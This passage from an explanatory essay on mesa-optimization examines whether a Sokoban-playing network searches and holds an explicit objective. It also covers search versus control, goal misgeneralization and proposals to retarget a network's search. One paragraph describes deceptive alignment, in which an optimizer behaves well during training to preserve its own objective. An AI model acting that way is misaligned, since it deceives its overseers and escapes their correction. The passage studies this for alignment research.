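The comparison fails for route length, because a longer route lowers Q but not the path activations. In the level where a head start made the agent take the longer route, that route was 13 squares long and the other was 7, so the agent made six extra pushes and lost 0.6 points. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short of the target and the shorter one two squares short, the agent took the shorter one. Its choice depended on how much of each route was left to draw.

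The researchers interpret this as a difference in values, and say the network's "true value" is to find a valid plan quickly, not a short one. Another reading is that the network aims for what it was rewarded for but searches imperfectly. A navigation program that returned the first route it found would sometimes choose a long one, but few people would say that the program values long journeys. Both readings predict that the network will take whichever route it finishes planning first, so the experiment can't distinguish them.

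A stricter test is whether anything in the network fits the definition of an explicitly represented objective. There are three candidates:

- **The path activations** determine which route wins, but they are also the plan. An ordinary search program can give two scores to the same route if its objective changes. In this agent, nobody can change the score of a route without changing how strongly the network plans to take it.
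- **The target squares** are represented explicitly, in the entity channels, and routes grow backward from them. They tell the network where boxes should go, but they don't rank two routes that end at the same target.
- **The estimate of future reward** that the network produces at each step is closest to the training objective. But if the network computes it from the plan, as the researchers suspect, the estimate plays no part in choosing the plan.

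The path activations therefore look more like a plan with a tie-break than like an objective. The tie-break is partly useful, since activation is lower on routes that hit walls, but it also slightly favors "down" over "right" for reasons unrelated to the reward. Under the 2019 definition, the evidence for search is good, but whether the objective is explicit depends on how generously one reads "explicitly".

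The evidence for selection doesn't have the same problem. Taufeeque and colleagues followed the weights between the box-movement channels through training. For each saved copy of the network, they compared the average weight from a direction to itself (self) with the average weight between different directions (cross):

score = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The score is +1 whenever a direction strengthens itself and weakens the others, and −1 in the opposite case. It rose from about −1 to +1 within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps. The score measures which of these patterns is present, not how strong it is, and the weights kept growing for the rest of training. Still, the mechanism for choosing between directions formed early in training and persisted.

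### Optimization without a search, and without look-ahead

Some researchers think search is the wrong thing to look for. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that the most useful definition of "mesa-optimizer" doesn't require search. He distinguishes mesa-searchers, which run an internal optimization such as planning, from mesa-controllers, which steer effectively toward an objective by any method. A thermostat is a simple controller that keeps a room at 20 degrees by switching the heating on and off, without comparing plans.

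According to Demski's *Selection vs Control*, the 2019 definition covers only systems that select among candidates, which leaves out controllers. A controller may not represent its objective anywhere, in which case an observer has to infer it from behaviour, and more than one objective may fit the same behaviour.

Demski's main argument is that a controller and a searcher that are equally effective are equally concerning, because they have the same consequences. Demski also doubts that there is a clear line to draw, and describes a range that runs roughly as follows:

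1. Trying every possible strategy.
2. Heuristic search, which adds faster and smarter steps to trying things out.
3. Methods that exploit a problem's structure but still work through possibilities, such as binary search.
4. Methods that find an answer directly, without working through possibilities, as calculus often can.
5. Decision trees, which compress the right answers into a series of questions.
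6. Plain lookup tables.

The networks described so far fall at different points in this range. The Sokoban agent does a kind of heuristic search. Brinkmann's tree-climbing transformer is closer to a direct method, because each node has only one parent and the network never has to choose. The arithmetic neurons in Llama are closer to decision trees.

This broader definition covers almost anything competent, as Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected. Demski responded by excluding "totally myopic" systems, but didn't settle on a definition of myopic. A program that only answers questions well would then not count, because it doesn't steer the world in any direction. Most of the interpretability evidence can't show whether a network meets this definition, since it concerns how the network chooses a move, not whether it pursues anything across situations. An exception is the preference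 for quiet moves that Sandmann and colleagues measured in Leela's late layers. This preference pushes play in a consistent direction across many positions, apparently without any search.

Demski still treats internal structure as relevant, but suggests that an explicitly represented objective may matter more than search. A network's bad habits could all serve such an objective. A network without one might still learn bad habits from its training data, but there would be little reason for them to serve the same end.

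Language models that learn from examples in their prompts raise the opposite possibility, optimization without any look-ahead. A 2023 study by Johannes von Oswald and co-authors argued that transformers in effect perform linear regression on such examples. Suppose the prompt gives pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the model has to predict y for a new x. Linear regression looks for the number w that makes this error smallest:

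L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent starts at w = 0 and repeatedly updates it with a small step size η:

w ← w − η Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

After one optimization step, the prediction for the new x is η Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x), which weights each earlier y by the dot product of its x with the new x. A simplified attention head computes the same kind of sum, so a layer could in principle carry out that step.

If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η is 0.1, w goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches the correct value of 2. Part of the computation searches over values of w and moves toward those with a smaller error. It therefore resembles an optimizer in the 2019 sense, although the error function appears only in the form of the updates. Taufeeque and colleagues object that this is not agentic behaviour. The regression fits the examples in the prompt and does not involve future actions, so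 it does not support claims about planning.

### What a learned goal could change

Whether a network has an internal objective matters because training checks only what the network does on the training data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* points out that the network's objective has to agree with the training objective only on that data.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes where every door is red. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, but an agent that aimed for anything red would score the same in every training maze. If a new maze has blue doors and some other objects are red, the agent may go to a blue door or to a red object. If it goes to the red object, it can still navigate but is pursuing the wrong goal. Later researchers, including Langosco et al. and Shah et al. in 2022, studied this problem as goal misgeneralization.

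A network can misgeneralize without search. One that had only learned to turn toward red would also end up at the wrong object. Search makes the problem worse because an optimizer computes its actions from its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect it to pursue that objective more reliably in unfamiliar situations. Heuristics for finding red doors may fail when the maze changes shape, which would limit the harm, but an optimizer that seeks red things would find new ways to reach them.

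Mini and colleagues studied a network trained on mazes where "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" worked equally well. The network did not clearly learn either goal, so the idea of a single mesa-objective may describe such networks poorly.

The Sokoban agent gives only weak evidence that a learned goal can differ from the reward. Its neglect of route length changed its behaviour in a level where researchers had set the starting activations, but in ordinary play it usually takes the shorter route. It also keeps planning routes from boxes to targets in levels with more boxes than it saw in training, which is the behaviour that earns reward.

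Hubinger and colleagues also consider deceptive alignment, in which an optimizer understands its own training and behaves well during it to keep its objective. This requires much more than the ability to search. The Sokoban agent sees only a picture of the board, so it has no information about a training process to plan around.

### Pointing a search at a new target

If a network did have a search and a separate objective, researchers might be able to replace the objective. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, whose subtitle is "Just Retarget the Search". The plan has three steps:

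1. Find the network's own internal concept for what people want it to pursue, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

Wentworth thinks retargeting a network's internal search would remove the problem of a learned goal that differs from the training goal, because people would set the goal directly. The method leaves open which goal to set, and Wentworth doesn't think it is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. It also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that networks develop concepts people can recognize and use, and that they contain a search that can serve different targets.

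Commenters mostly objected to the assumption about search. One argued that a network can't check 10¹⁰⁰ plans if it can perform only 10¹⁵ operations. It might compare ten or a million plans, but most of the work would then be choosing which plans to consider, and the way it chooses may suit only the original goal. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. If its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its rules for recognizing winning moves and its precomputed endgame tables would be useless.

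Wentworth replied that a search can generate heuristics that don't depend on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance ignoring walls is a usable estimate of how far away the goal is, for any start and any destination. Wentworth also noted that people can take on very different tasks, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice or settling a noise complaint, without learning a new way to think each time. The disagreement is largely about whether trained networks contain a general routine that they apply to many subproblems or methods that training has fitted closely to one goal.

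The Sokoban agent has learned some rules that depend on its goal and some that don't. Its extension kernels encode how boxes move, which is the same for any goal. Its search is retargetable in the limited sense that it reads the targets from the board and so aims at different squares in each level. But it has also learned rules that help it avoid making a level unsolvable, and these would be little help if the goal were, for example, to keep boxes off the targets. Editing the entity channels to mark a different square as a target would be a modest test of retargeting, because success would show that the search can aim at another location, but not at another kind of goal.

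Steering experiments are the nearest thing to retargeting, and many of them changed the path to a goal and not the goal itself.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What the network then did | Whether the goal changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | The planned route on certain squares | Solved the level by the longer route | No |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | Path channels | Moved in a different direction | Not tested, because they measured only the next move |
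| Sandmann and colleagues, Leela | A general concern with the opponent's threats | Found more winning sacrifices | No, but its preferences among moves did |
| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | The planned last word of a line | Often wrote a line that led to the new word | Yes, within one line |
| Mini and colleagues, maze network | One activation | Often headed for a new location | Yes, the destination |

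Bush and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the agent still solved the level, so their design required the goal to stay the same. Their results therefore can't show whether the network has a goal that someone could replace.

The last two experiments changed something like a goal, but neither network is known to search for a way to reach the new goal. Haiku may choose each word to fit the planned ending without searching, and the maze network may not plan a route at all.

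The Leela experiment comes closest to editing a scoring rule, because using the same vector in every position shifted which kinds of move the network favoured. But the vector probably changed only one of many influences on the move scores, and the steered network solved more puzzles than before, so it was presumably still playing to win.
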